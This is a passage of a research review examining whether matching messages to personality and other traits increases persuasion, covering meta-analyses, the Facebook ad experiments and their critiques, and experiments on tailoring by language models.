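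The average correlation between getting a matched message and responding as its sender hoped was r = .20 (95% confidence interval .18 to .22). This corresponds to a d of about 0.40, which means the average person who read a matched message responded more favorably than about 66% of those who read the alternative. Earlier meta-analyses of other kinds of tailoring, such as matching a message to someone's age or health beliefs, mostly found average effects below r = .10.

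In this meta-analysis, "motivational" matching covers not only personality but also cultural values, political leanings, reasons for volunteering, and the purpose of a product, as when an advertisement for chocolate stresses taste and one for granola bars stresses nutrition. The .20 is therefore not an estimate for Big Five targeting alone. The effect averaged .17 for matching to a characteristic of the person and .22 for matching to the situation or product.

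The average also depended on what the researchers measured. These are the results of direct comparisons between a matched message and an alternative:

| Outcome | Studies | Average r | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 364 | .21 | −.46 to .73 |
| Intentions | 369 | .19 | −.36 to .65 |
| Observed behavior | 62 | .18 | −.26 to .56 |
| Self-reported behavior | 56 | .08 | −.27 to .40 |

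The row for observed behavior, which includes purchase records and observations by research staff, matters most for judging persuasive effect. Its figure is close to those for attitudes and intentions, although it rests on far fewer studies. The figure for self-reported behavior may be low mainly because many of those studies were smoking trials, and smoking is hard to change with any message.

Almost all the evidence on attitudes and intentions comes from the day people read the message. The meta-analysis has 2,194 same-day results for attitudes, nine from one to six months later, and none after that. Matching effects were smaller in studies that measured them after a longer delay, but those studies tended to be the smoking trials, so it is hard to tell how quickly the advantage fades. Nearly two thirds of the studies used college or university students, and most samples came from North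 America.

### How reliable is the average?

The prediction intervals in the table are very wide, running from −.38 to .66 for all outcomes together. A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average effect, while a prediction interval shows where the effect in a new study is likely to fall. The spread that Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimated implies that about one effect in four is below zero, meaning the matched message did worse than the alternative. They have high confidence that the average lies between .10 and .30, but only moderate confidence that any new study would find a benefit.

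Tests of whether the published record exaggerates the effect gave mixed results. Of 152 tests for various kinds of bias, 32 were statistically significant, with 18 suggesting that the estimates were too high and 14 that they were too low. Studies with smaller samples reported slightly larger effects, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. But dissertations, which researchers can find whether or not a journal accepted them, did not report significantly smaller effects than journal articles.

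The more worrying evidence comes from experiments that show two messages to two groups and test whether each group responds better to the message matched to it. Their average effects were somewhat higher, from .20 to .24 depending on the outcome, but a large share of the results only just reached statistical significance. This can happen when researchers adjust an analysis until the result is significant. Very few of the studies had registered their plans in advance, which would have made such adjustments visible. The true average could well be somewhat below .20, but there would have to be a great many unreported null results for it to be zero.

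Matching effects also varied with how researchers established a person's motive. They averaged .22 when researchers created the motive, .17 when they measured it and .14 when they inferred it from group membership, though the difference between measuring and inferring was not statistically significant. The lower figures are a better guide to targeting outside the laboratory, because advertisers can sometimes include a cue in the message to bring out a motive but can't have customers complete a task first.

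### Compared with what?

Suppose people rate a charity at 50 out of 100 on average after reading a generic message, 52 after a matched message, and 45 after a mismatched one. The matching effect is 7 points when measured against the mismatched message but only 2 against the generic one. Five of those 7 points come from the mismatched message lowering ratings, which a campaign could avoid by sending everyone the generic message.

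Many experiments have no generic message. In the phone study, for example, all five advertisements targeted a trait, so the results can't show whether a matched advertisement would beat a plain description of the phone. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues sorted the experiments in their meta-analysis by the kind of message on the other side of the comparison:

| Matched message compared with | Average r |
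|---|---|
| A message that conflicts with the reader's motive | .30 |
| A mismatched message that may or may not conflict with it | .28 |
| A message that neither fits nor conflicts | .19 |
| A generic message | .17 |
| A message that mixes appeals to different groups | .17 |
| A message matched to fewer characteristics | .16 |

The experiments in the last row directly tested whether matching a message to more of a person's characteristics makes it more persuasive, and they are good evidence that it does. This is relevant to any system that has a lot of information about a person.

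The rows in the table come from different experiments on different subjects, so the differences between them are unreliable. More than half of the .30 remains when the alternative is a generic message, which suggests that matching itself helps, but separating its benefit from the harm of mismatching requires an experiment with matched, mismatched and generic messages.

### The cost of a mismatch

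Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, ran two experiments on this question with American adults. In the first, 689 people read about volunteering at a recycling plant. All the descriptions were broadly favorable but mentioned some drawbacks. In six versions, the drawbacks conflicted with a particular reason for volunteering. In the version about wanting to learn, current volunteers warned that the supervisor might give inaccurate information about the work. A seventh version mentioned only vague drawbacks.

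Readers of the vague version rated volunteering there at 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The average fell to 4.7 when the drawback conflicted with one of the reader's less important motives, and to 4.2 when it conflicted with a more important one. The first drop may have little to do with matching, because a specific complaint about a workplace is probably more off-putting to any reader than a vague one. The second drop, of 0.29 standard deviations, is cleaner evidence for matching, since both groups read the same six versions and differed in how much they cared about the motive the drawback conflicted with.

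The second experiment, which the researchers registered in advance, included all three kinds of message. The 1,101 participants were split about evenly among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each saw one of three advertisements for a fictional charity that worked to reduce crime. The liberal version promised services such as education for people with criminal records, the conservative one promised neighborhood watch groups, and the neutral one promised programs designed with community leaders. The liberal and conservative versions also described the charity's goals in openly political terms.

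For moderate liberals, the liberal advertisement improved attitudes to the charity by 0.07 standard deviations compared with the neutral one. The conservative advertisement worsened them by 1.05, a loss 15 times as large as the gain. For moderate conservatives, the researchers' regression results imply the same gain from the matched advertisement and a loss of about 0.60 from the mismatched one. Only people near the ends of the political scale responded significantly better to their own side's advertisement than to the neutral one. The mismatched advertisement also made people more willing to act against the charity, for example by discouraging a friend from volunteering, while the matched one had no significant effect on this willingness.

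Liberals preferred the liberal version of the advertisement and conservatives the conservative one, but a neutral message would have served the charity about as well with most people and better with those in the middle. At the exact center of the political scale, the liberal version lowered attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation and the conservative version by about half of one. This suggests that people partly penalized the charity for taking sides at all. Without the neutral advertisement for comparison, the results would have looked like a clear success for matching.

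American party politics is close to a worst case for mismatching, which is partly why the researchers chose it. They expect smaller penalties when a message appeals to a value that the reader holds less strongly but doesn't oppose. Most personality advertising is probably like that. An introvert may be indifferent to a phone advertised as exciting, but is unlikely to object to it. Still, the experiment shows how misleading it can be to compare matched messages with mismatched ones.

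### When the targeting is wrong

The cost of mismatching matters most when a campaign has to guess people's traits. Take the charity with scores of 52, 50 and 45, and suppose its audience divides evenly into two types. If the campaign guesses a person's type correctly with probability p, the average score is:

52p + 45(1 − p)

This exceeds the generic message's 50 only if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. As explained earlier, typical computer predictions of personality place only about 60% of people in the correct half of a trait. At that accuracy, the targeted campaign would average 49.2, less than the generic message. At 75% accuracy, roughly what the best result for language models implies, it would average 50.25. With the gains and losses that Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found for moderate liberals, a campaign would need about 94% accuracy to match the generic message.

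The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because most wrong guesses are about people near the middle of a trait, who probably lose little from getting the wrong message. A sensible campaign would also send matched messages only to people whose traits it could predict confidently, and send everyone else the generic message. That makes targeting safer but limits how many people it can affect.

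### Small effects and large audiences

Matching seems to have a fairly large effect compared with other choices a message writer makes. More than 1,100 experiments have tested 30 such choices, including whether to tell a story, use humor, answer the other side's arguments, or stress gains instead of losses. The typical choice has an effect of about r = .10, half the average for motivational matching. For 28 of the 30, the prediction interval includes both positive and negative effects, so the version that is more persuasive on average will sometimes do worse than the alternative.

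So far, the data don't show that these choices work much better under particular conditions than they do on average. Even in the most favorable cases, specifying one condition, such as the kind of audience or topic, typically raised r by only .06, and specifying two raised it by .07. The results were also hardly more consistent. This is a reason to doubt that the right words for the right person make a large and dependable difference, as targeting assumes. But most of the conditions were ones that a researcher can easily identify from a published study, so subtler ones may matter more.

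The difference between two messages can be small even when both are persuasive. In defense of matching, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out that matching's effect of .20 comes on top of whatever the comparison message achieves. They add that a short automated message can reach a huge audience, so its total effect may exceed that of intensive counseling for a few people. If a matched message persuaded two more people per thousand than a generic one, a campaign that reached ten million people would persuade 20,000 more, enough to decide a close election.

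Scale also multiplies failures, and campaigners can't know in advance whether their matched message will backfire. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues therefore advise testing it on a small group first. A charity that sends one letter a year may find that hard, but an online advertiser can test many versions in a day and drop the ones that fail. Inconsistent matching effects are therefore much less of an obstacle for anyone who can measure what people do after reading.

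## Do personality-matched advertisements work in the field?

Online advertisers can count clicks and purchases, so advertising is the obvious place to check the laboratory results. In the best-known attempt, Matz and colleagues ran three Facebook experiments advertising a beauty retailer and two phone games to about 3.7 million people.

### From Likes to audiences

To find pages whose fans differed in personality, the researchers used data from myPersonality, an app whose users had filled in a personality questionnaire and shared their Likes. For each page, they averaged the trait scores of everyone who liked it, then picked the pages with the highest and lowest averages. For extraversion, they kept only pages that had at least 400 fans in the data and whose fans were close to average on the other four traits. Facebook then showed the advertisements to people associated with at least one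 of the chosen pages, so targeting a person required only a single Like.

A single Like is weak evidence of someone's personality. Fans of the "extraverted" pages averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean on extraversion, and fans of the "introverted" pages averaged only 0.20 below it. If scores follow a bell curve, about 42% of the audience targeted as introverted were more extraverted than average.

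### Cosmetics, crosswords and bubbles

In the largest experiment, researchers advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40 for a week. Designers made five advertisements for extraverts and five for introverts, and the researchers showed both sets to both audiences. The campaign reached 3,129,993 women and led to 10,346 clicks and 390 purchases. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality led to more purchases than mismatched ones, but not to more clicks.

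Most of the difference came from the introverted audience, which made 15.9 purchases per 100,000 women reached with the introverted advertisements and 8.1 with the extraverted ones. The extraverted audience made 14.4 with the extraverted advertisements and 11.4 with the introverted ones, a gap that would not be statistically significant on its own.

The second experiment advertised a crossword app for twelve days to Americans high or low in openness. It reached 84,176 people, who clicked 1,130 times and installed the app 500 times. Matching increased both clicks and installs overall, but the extra installs came only from people low in openness, who installed the app at a rate of 956 per 100,000 after the matched advertisement and 415 after the mismatched one. People high in openness installed it slightly less often after the matched advertisement (478 against 537), though that difference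 could easily be due to chance.

The third experiment used a games company's existing advertising audience, American women aged 35 and over who were connected to games similar to its bubble shooter. Their Likes suggested that they were fairly introverted. The researchers tested the company's standard text, which began "Ready? FIRE!", against a calmer one: "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The two versions reached 534,250 people, and the calmer one got more clicks and installs. But the experiment tested only this audience, so the calmer text might have done better with extraverts too. Matz and colleagues report additional evidence that the calmer text's general appeal was not the whole explanation.

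Here are all six outcomes per 100,000 people reached. The first two experiments compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones, and the third compared them with the company's standard advertisement.

| Product | Outcome | Matched | Comparison | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Clicks | 330 | 331 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Beauty retailer | Purchases | 15 | 10 | 1.54 (1.25 to 1.90) |
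| Crossword app | Clicks | 1,523 | 1,109 | 1.38 (1.22 to 1.56) |
| Crossword app | Installs | 661 | 507 | 1.31 (1.09 to 1.58) |
| Bubble shooter | Clicks | 734 | 563 | 1.30 (1.22 to 1.40) |
| Bubble shooter | Installs | 374 | 324 | 1.15 (1.05 to 1.27) |

The paper's headline claim that matching produced "up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases" combines the best results of two different experiments. The 40% comes from the crossword app and amounts to about 413 extra clicks per 100,000 people. The 50% comes from the beauty retailer and amounts to about five extra purchases per 100,000 people. The beauty retailer's experiment was also the only one in which matching did not increase clicks.

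A difference of five in 100,000 is a tiny change in people's behavior, but it matters to a business. The retailer spent about £1,900 on each set of advertisements and got 238 purchases from the matched ones, compared with 152 from the mismatched ones.

The retailer's results also show that clicks can be a poor proxy for purchases. About 46 of every 1,000 clicks on matched advertisements led to a purchase, compared with 30 of every 1,000 on mismatched ones. Anyone who judged the advertisements by clicks, or trained a model on clicks, would have concluded that matching made no difference.

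### Who saw which advertisement?

In a 2018 letter to the journal that had published the experiments, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook's software influenced who saw each advertisement. The groups being compared were therefore not random samples of the same population.

The objection depends on how Facebook delivers advertisements. An advertiser describes an audience and sets a budget, which usually covers only part of that audience. Whenever Facebook could show someone an advertisement, it holds an auction among the advertisers targeting that person. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains that the highest bid doesn't necessarily win, because the system also favors advertisements that it predicts are likely to get the person to do what the advertiser wants, such as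 click or buy. Two advertisements for the same audience can therefore reach different people, and a difference in sales may come from who saw each advertisement rather than from its wording.

Suppose half of an audience are keen shoppers, who make 20 purchases per 100,000 people, and the other half make 5. In the first scenario below, matching has no effect, but the delivery system happens to show the matched advertisement mostly to keen shoppers. In the second, matching raises purchases by 50% in both groups, but the system shows the matched advertisement mostly to the less keen shoppers.

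| Scenario | Advertisement | Keen shoppers among viewers | Purchases per 100,000: keen / other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching does nothing | Matched | two thirds | 20 / 5 | 15 |
| Matching does nothing | Mismatched | one third | 20 / 5 | 10 |
| Matching raises sales by half | Matched | one third | 30 / 7.5 | 15 |
| Matching raises sales by half | Mismatched | two thirds | 20 / 5 | 15 |

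The first scenario reproduces the beauty retailer's result without any persuasion. The second hides a large effect completely.

Ad delivery does skew in practice. *Algorithmic Bias?* describes an advertisement for science and technology careers that the advertiser asked Facebook to show to both men and women in 191 countries. Over 20% more men than women saw it. Possible causes of such skews include predicted interest and price. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) points out that when many advertisers compete for a group, an advertiser with a small budget may fail to reach that group without meaning to exclude it.

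Facebook's own testing tools don't remove the problem. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) describes a 2018 test of 14 advertisements in Detroit, 12 of them recruiting for city jobs. Facebook randomly assigned which advertisement each user could see, but its delivery system then selected which of those users saw it. Women were 52.2% of the people who saw the advertisements for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw the ones for patrol officers. Braun and Schwartz call this divergent delivery and show mathematically that it can change the size of the measured difference between two advertisements, or even reverse it.

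### Does the reply answer the objection?

*Reply to Eckles et al* agrees that delivery algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but says they are unlikely to have produced these results.

The pattern of sales gives them some support, because each set of advertisements sold better to its own audience. If Facebook had simply found keener shoppers for the introverted advertisements, those advertisements would have sold better to both audiences. Delivery alone could have produced the pattern only if the system had found the keener introverts for the introverted advertisements and the keener extraverts for the extraverted ones. The results also held when the researchers adjusted for age and, with the crossword app, for gender.

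But the system predicts each person's response to each advertisement, so such a skew is possible. Adjusting for age and gender can't rule it out, because buyers were so rare. If one woman in 1,000 is at all interested in this retailer and a tenth of the interested women buy, there are 10 purchases per 100,000 women. If the delivery system raises that share to 1.5 interested women per 1,000 for the matched advertisement, purchases rise to 15 per 100,000. The two groups would still look almost identical in age and in nearly everything else that an outside researcher could check.

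The weak trait signal is another reason for doubt. Matz and colleagues argue that their estimates are conservative because a fuller profile would allow better targeting than a single Like. That is reasonable if matching caused the difference, but the matched advertisements sold nearly twice as much to an introverted audience that was barely more introverted than average. For personality to explain this, the effect on the real introverts would have to be far larger than is typical in the laboratory studies. It seems more likely that something else contributed, such as delivery or some other taste that fans of "Stargate" and "Computers" share.

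So the reply answers the crude version of the objection but not the subtler one. The experiments are decent evidence that the targeted campaigns sold more, but much weaker evidence that the wording changed anyone's mind because it fitted their personality. An advertiser may not care about the distinction, since Facebook would also skew the delivery of a real campaign. It matters a great deal to anyone asking whether a chatbot could persuade people by fitting its wording to their personality, because no ad auction selects a chatbot's audience.

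### Too few clicks to matter?

Marketing researchers Byron Sharp, Nick Danenberg and Steven Bellman raised separate objections. The Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *Advertising Got Micropersonal* presents Sharp and Danenberg's argument that the beauty retailer's click rates were below the Facebook average, and that the highest rate came from an advertisement designed for extraverts but shown to introverts.

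The second point is true but proves little. The mismatched advertisement got 356 clicks per 100,000 introverts and the matched one got 346, a difference well within chance. The introverted audience clicked slightly more on every advertisement. However, matching had no effect on clicks in by far the largest of the three experiments.

One advertisement can still outsell another when both get few clicks, so low click rates don't undermine the comparison of purchases either. But more than 99.9% of the women bought nothing, whichever advertisement they saw. Together with the low click rates, this undermines the idea of mind control by advertising, which the institute mainly disputed.

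Sharp and Danenberg's best argument is that narrowly targeted campaigns often report high returns because they reach people who were likely to buy anyway. Matz and colleagues reported returns of about 410% on the matched advertisements and between 219% and 300% on the mismatched ones. Some of the campaign's 390 purchases would probably have happened without it, but nobody knows how many because the experiment had no group that saw no advertisement. Neither this experiment nor the one for the crossword app included a generic advertisement, so part of each matching effect may come from mismatched advertisements putting people off.

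### What would settle it?

Burtch and colleagues measured how much Meta, Facebook's owner, skews ad delivery in ordinary tests. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, and the fifth, Brett Gordon, co-signed the 2018 objection. They checked 86 characteristics of the people in each test, including all 72 numbers in the user vector that Meta's system uses to rank advertisements.

A Lift test randomly withholds a campaign from some users, so it compares people who could see an advertisement with similar people who couldn't. An A/B test compares two campaigns and has no control group. In 3,204 Lift tests, about 5% of the differences between groups were statistically significant, which is what chance would produce. In 181,890 A/B tests, 25% of the differences were significant. In 22% of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations.

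Part of that imbalance arises because advertisers often give the two campaigns different audiences or budgets, but some remains even when these settings match. Among tests with the same audience, budget, bids and goal, 14.4% of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations when the goal was purchases or similar actions. The figure was 5.1% when the goal was awareness, because the system then optimizes for reaching many people and selects less for likely buyers.

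A Lift test in a personality experiment would show whether each advertisement sold anything, which would answer Sharp and Danenberg's objection but not fully answer Eckles, Gordon and Johnson's. As Braun and Schwartz point out, each advertisement's lift applies to the people the system picked for that advertisement, so comparing two lifts still doesn't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the audience. Delivery was skewed in their Detroit test even though it had the same kind of control groups as a Lift test.

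A better option is to restrict the delivery system as much as possible. Burtch and colleagues looked for A/B tests that used one still image per campaign, had an awareness goal and showed people the advertisement only about once. Only three tests in their sample qualified, but they found 17 more from the previous two years. None of the 20 showed overall signs of imbalance. Neither did a test that one of the researchers ran for this purpose, with five advertisements, identical settings, a limit of one view per person per week and placement only in the Facebook news feed. These results are encouraging, but 21 tests is a small number, and Burtch and colleagues warn that such settings can't guarantee balance.

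Outside researchers are also limited because Meta shows them little more than the age and gender of the people reached. Analyses in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, a 2026 field study, suggested that Meta had not distributed the advertisements at random. Because the researchers had only aggregate data, they could not work out how much this had affected their results.

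A convincing test of personality matching would start with people who have taken a personality questionnaire, so that messages could be matched to each person's own traits instead of the average traits of a page's fans. It would randomly assign each person to a matched, mismatched or generic message, or to none. It would then compare purchases, not clicks, across everyone assigned to each group, including people who never noticed the message. On Facebook, the test would also need the strict settings that Burtch and colleagues describe. Under those settings the ads wouldn't be aimed at likely buyers, so fewer people would buy and the sample would have to be very large.

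The other option is to avoid the auction altogether. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports experiments from 2025 that did this with real political advertisements. The researchers took 1,552 messages that had run on Facebook in Britain, used a language model to score how well each would appeal to people high in openness, and showed a selection directly to participants. The targeted advertisements kept an advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. An ad delivery system could not have caused this result, but participants saw the advertisements in a study rather than in daily life, and the researchers measured how persuasive the messages were, not what people did afterwards.

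A retailer could combine the strengths of both approaches by randomizing the emails it sends to its own customers and counting their purchases. A chatbot company could do the same with its users, since it writes every reply and can see at least some of what people do next.

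## Does tailoring by language models add persuasive force?

In the Facebook experiments, people wrote every advertisement, so each audience saw only a handful of versions. A language model can write a new message for every reader at almost no cost. This makes it easy to confuse the claim that AI text persuades people with the claim that tailoring the text to the reader makes it more persuasive. There is now strong evidence for the first claim, but the evidence for the second is mixed, and where tailoring has helped, the gains have mostly been small.

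### How well does AI persuade without a profile?

Early language models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies from before late May 2025, with 17,422 participants in total, and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between AI and human persuaders. Three of the seven studies used versions of GPT-3.

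Newer models do much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a non-political subject, AI moved opinions by about 14 points, elite competitive debaters by 8 and professional canvassers by 7. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers by 7. The effects on opinion mostly wore off. A shift of about 13 points right after the conversation had shrunk to 2 at follow-up, a median of ten months later.

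For the policy conversations, the researchers prompted the models to supply information, the approach that had worked best in an earlier study of 76,977 people. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and writing speeds, they made about 12 and were only as persuasive as debaters who had practiced against them. The quantity of information therefore seems to explain most of AI's persuasive advantage over people. A model in conversation can also adapt to what a person says, but these experiments did not isolate how much that helped.

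### Early results in favor of tailoring

Much of the early evidence for tailoring comes from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which reports seven experiments led by Matz, who had also run the Facebook campaigns. In the first, 120 participants compared pairs of iPhone advertisements that GPT-3 had written for people at opposite ends of a trait. The more extraverted participants were, the more they favored the version written for extraverts. Openness and conscientiousness showed the same pattern, but agreeableness did not. In a larger repeat, telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities made no significant difference.

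In one experiment, everyone rated every phone advertisement, and people one standard deviation higher in extraversion said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverted advertisement. But seeing versions side by side draws attention to how they differ, so each of 320 people in a later, preregistered experiment saw just one phone advertisement and one speech about climate action. They still rated the matched messages as more effective, but matching had no significant effect on how much they said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

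The last experiment compared tailored advertisements with generic ones. Matz and colleagues already had personality scores for 297 people, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement tailored to their most distinctive trait. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than those who first saw a generic one, on a scale that went up to $2,000. For Nike sneakers, tailoring had no significant effect on ratings or the price people said they would pay.

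However, nobody in that experiment saw an advertisement written for someone else's personality. Mentioning a personality in the prompt may produce a livelier advertisement. All three tailored Rome advertisements printed in the paper are longer than the generic one, and readers of any personality might have preferred them. Some of the $117 could therefore come from the writing being better, whether or not it matched the reader's personality. The amount was also hypothetical, since nobody booked a trip.

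Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) extended the idea to politics. They found that political ads written by ChatGPT were more persuasive when they matched the reader's openness than when they clashed with it, according to *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026). Part of that difference may come from the mismatch making ads less persuasive, and other researchers describe the individual effects as small.

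*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provided the first good evidence from conversation. In the experiment, 900 people debated a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half the opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this profile raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who had no profile.

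That figure combines the effects of using AI and of tailoring. Without the profile, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22% relative to human opponents, which was not a significant difference. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives an odds ratio of about 1.5 for the profile alone. That effect was only just significant (P = 0.04). Human debaters did no better with the profile than without it.

It isn't clear what GPT-4 did with the information. Its tailored and untailored arguments were very similar on the measures of style that Salvi and colleagues checked. They had also told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not present as many facts as the models did in 2026. Choosing the right argument may matter more when a model has room for only one.

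### A null result and the argument over it

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, compared all three kinds of message. GPT-4 wrote short political messages live, using up to nine of each participant's demographic and political attributes, such as age and party. Other participants got a message written for attributes they didn't have, or a generic message meant to be the best available for everyone. These are the effects on opinion, in percentage points, compared with a control group:

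| Issue | Matched | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the matched messages did not differ significantly in effect from the mismatched messages or the generic one. On China and NATO, they did significantly worse than the generic message. On NATO, they had nearly six times the effect of the mismatched messages, so comparing only matched and mismatched messages would have wrongly suggested that tailoring helped.

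The difference between matched and generic messages was not statistically significant, but an imprecise study can miss a real effect. The reported averages and P value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for that difference, so tailoring might have added a little, but probably less than a point. Giving GPT-4 more attributes did not significantly help either.

Targeting can work only if different people respond best to different messages. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that people usually react similarly to political messages, and suggest that the best case for a policy may be the same for most readers. They also say GPT-4 may have misjudged what each group believes. Training on pooled human preferences could have made this worse by pushing the model toward one typical view per group, so that a message for Democrats reads like a caricature of what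 Democrats want to hear.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz answered in a letter arguing that researchers should ask when AI tailoring works, not whether it does. They objected that GPT-4 had barely tailored the messages and that simple demographics are a poor substitute for psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted that the messages were barely tailored. Participants who got a matched message were only about four percentage points more likely than those who got a generic one to say their message would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. But they rejected the objection to demographics, because age, race and party strongly shape political opinions and are the data real campaigns have.

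The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Hackenburg and Margetts had already written that tailoring might show an advantage with better models or prompts, and a test of one model prompted one way couldn't settle whether tailoring helps in general. They have the better argument about the value of demographics, because Salvi and colleagues also gave GPT-4 only demographic and political facts, and the profile did seem to help.

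### Style at the expense of the argument

Tailoring to psychological traits has not worked reliably either. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment, first published in 2024, in which GPT-3.5 wrote one-line phone advertisements for people high in openness or neuroticism. After seeing the advertisement for openness, open readers rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 among other readers. Neurotic readers rated the advertisement for neuroticism slightly lower than other readers did, though the difference was not significant. Both comparisons are between different people reading the same text, so open people may simply be keener on new phones. The experiment had no generic advertisement for comparison. In the researchers' newer experiment, which did no tailoring, 59% of 800 people preferred an AI advertisement to a human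 one.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write advertisements for smartwatches and flu vaccination aimed at people high or low in openness or conscientiousness, and 189 Chinese adults compared the versions in pairs. Matching the advertisement to the person's trait worked in only one of the four combinations of product and trait, the vaccine messages for conscientiousness.

The smartwatch advertisements suggest why. The version for people low in openness listed health data, calls and payments. The version for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and hardly mentioned what it did. GPT-4 had used arty language to appeal to open readers but left out the best reasons to buy a smartwatch, so those readers were choosing between a style that suited them and a stronger argument.

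In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 to cover the same core features in both versions and vary only the presentation. Matching now had significant effects in nearly every comparison, with differences of 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations between people high and low in a trait. In a third experiment with five new topics, the effects were significant in 16 of 18 comparisons.

Fixing the content is a sensible precaution when tailoring a message, but the evidence that it makes matching stronger is indirect. The researchers tested free and fixed content on different samples rather than randomly assigning people to one or the other. The one effect with free content, for conscientiousness and vaccination, was at least 0.64 standard deviations, larger than any effect in the second experiment. So fixing the content made matching more consistent, but not clearly more powerful. All 618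 participants across the three experiments chose between a version for their end of the trait and one for the opposite end. They rated how the messages affected them and never saw a generic message.

### Framings that suit every reader

In the same experiments, some styles suited a subject regardless of who was reading. Most people preferred the extraverted advertisement for a music festival and the agreeable appeal for disaster relief. For flu vaccination, they preferred the conscientious message and the down-to-earth one. Xu and colleagues call these shared expectations topic stereotypes. They found no clear preference among messages about bottled water, which they had chosen as a neutral subject.

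A topic stereotype can make tailoring counterproductive even when matching has a real effect. For the music festival, the average preference for the extraverted advertisement was at least 0.65 standard deviations from neutral. Even the largest matching effect in that experiment, 0.68, would put introverts only about 0.34 below that average, so they would still prefer the extraverted advertisement by about 0.3 standard deviations. A campaign that sent introverts the introverted version would send them the one they liked less, even though they liked it more than extraverts did.

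A tailored message may beat a generic one just because its style suits the topic. Showing the same message to people with the opposite trait would test whether matching it to the reader's trait mattered.

### Do tailored appeals raise more money?

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) included all three kinds of message and measured real but very small donations. Americans read six posts that appeared to come from cancer charities, and they could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. The matched posts fitted the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity.

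In the first experiment, with 658 people, matched posts raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, matched posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. Matched posts therefore received 23% more than generic ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent per post.

That positive result is weaker evidence about language models than it seems, because the researchers reused the AI posts from the first experiment and replaced only the human ones. The original human writers had studied behavioral science and wrote for all kinds of people. The new writers were ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a bonus. They may have known better what would appeal to their own group, so some of the new gain could come from human tailoring. The benefit of matching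 did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so the experiment can't show whether it did.

Participants' ratings also suggest that AI tailoring added little. In the second experiment, they rated GPT-4.5's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its matched posts 4.93 and its mismatched posts 4.55.

### When people misjudge what persuades them

As in the laboratory research, though, ratings of persuasiveness can mislead. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in Britain discussed a subject such as taxes on the rich with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers randomly gave the model an introverted or extraverted manner and a position for or against the subject under discussion.

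Matching the model's personality to the participant's did not significantly affect how much opinions changed. Introverts trusted the introverted model less than extraverts did, possibly because neither side kept the conversation going. The study tested whether people are more easily persuaded by a model that resembles them. It did not test the effect of choosing arguments to suit each person, which a chatbot could do while keeping the same personality for everyone.

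Whether the model shared the participant's opinion had a much larger effect on ratings. Participants found a model that agreed with them more trustworthy, competent and persuasive, but their opinions moved more after talking to a model that disagreed.

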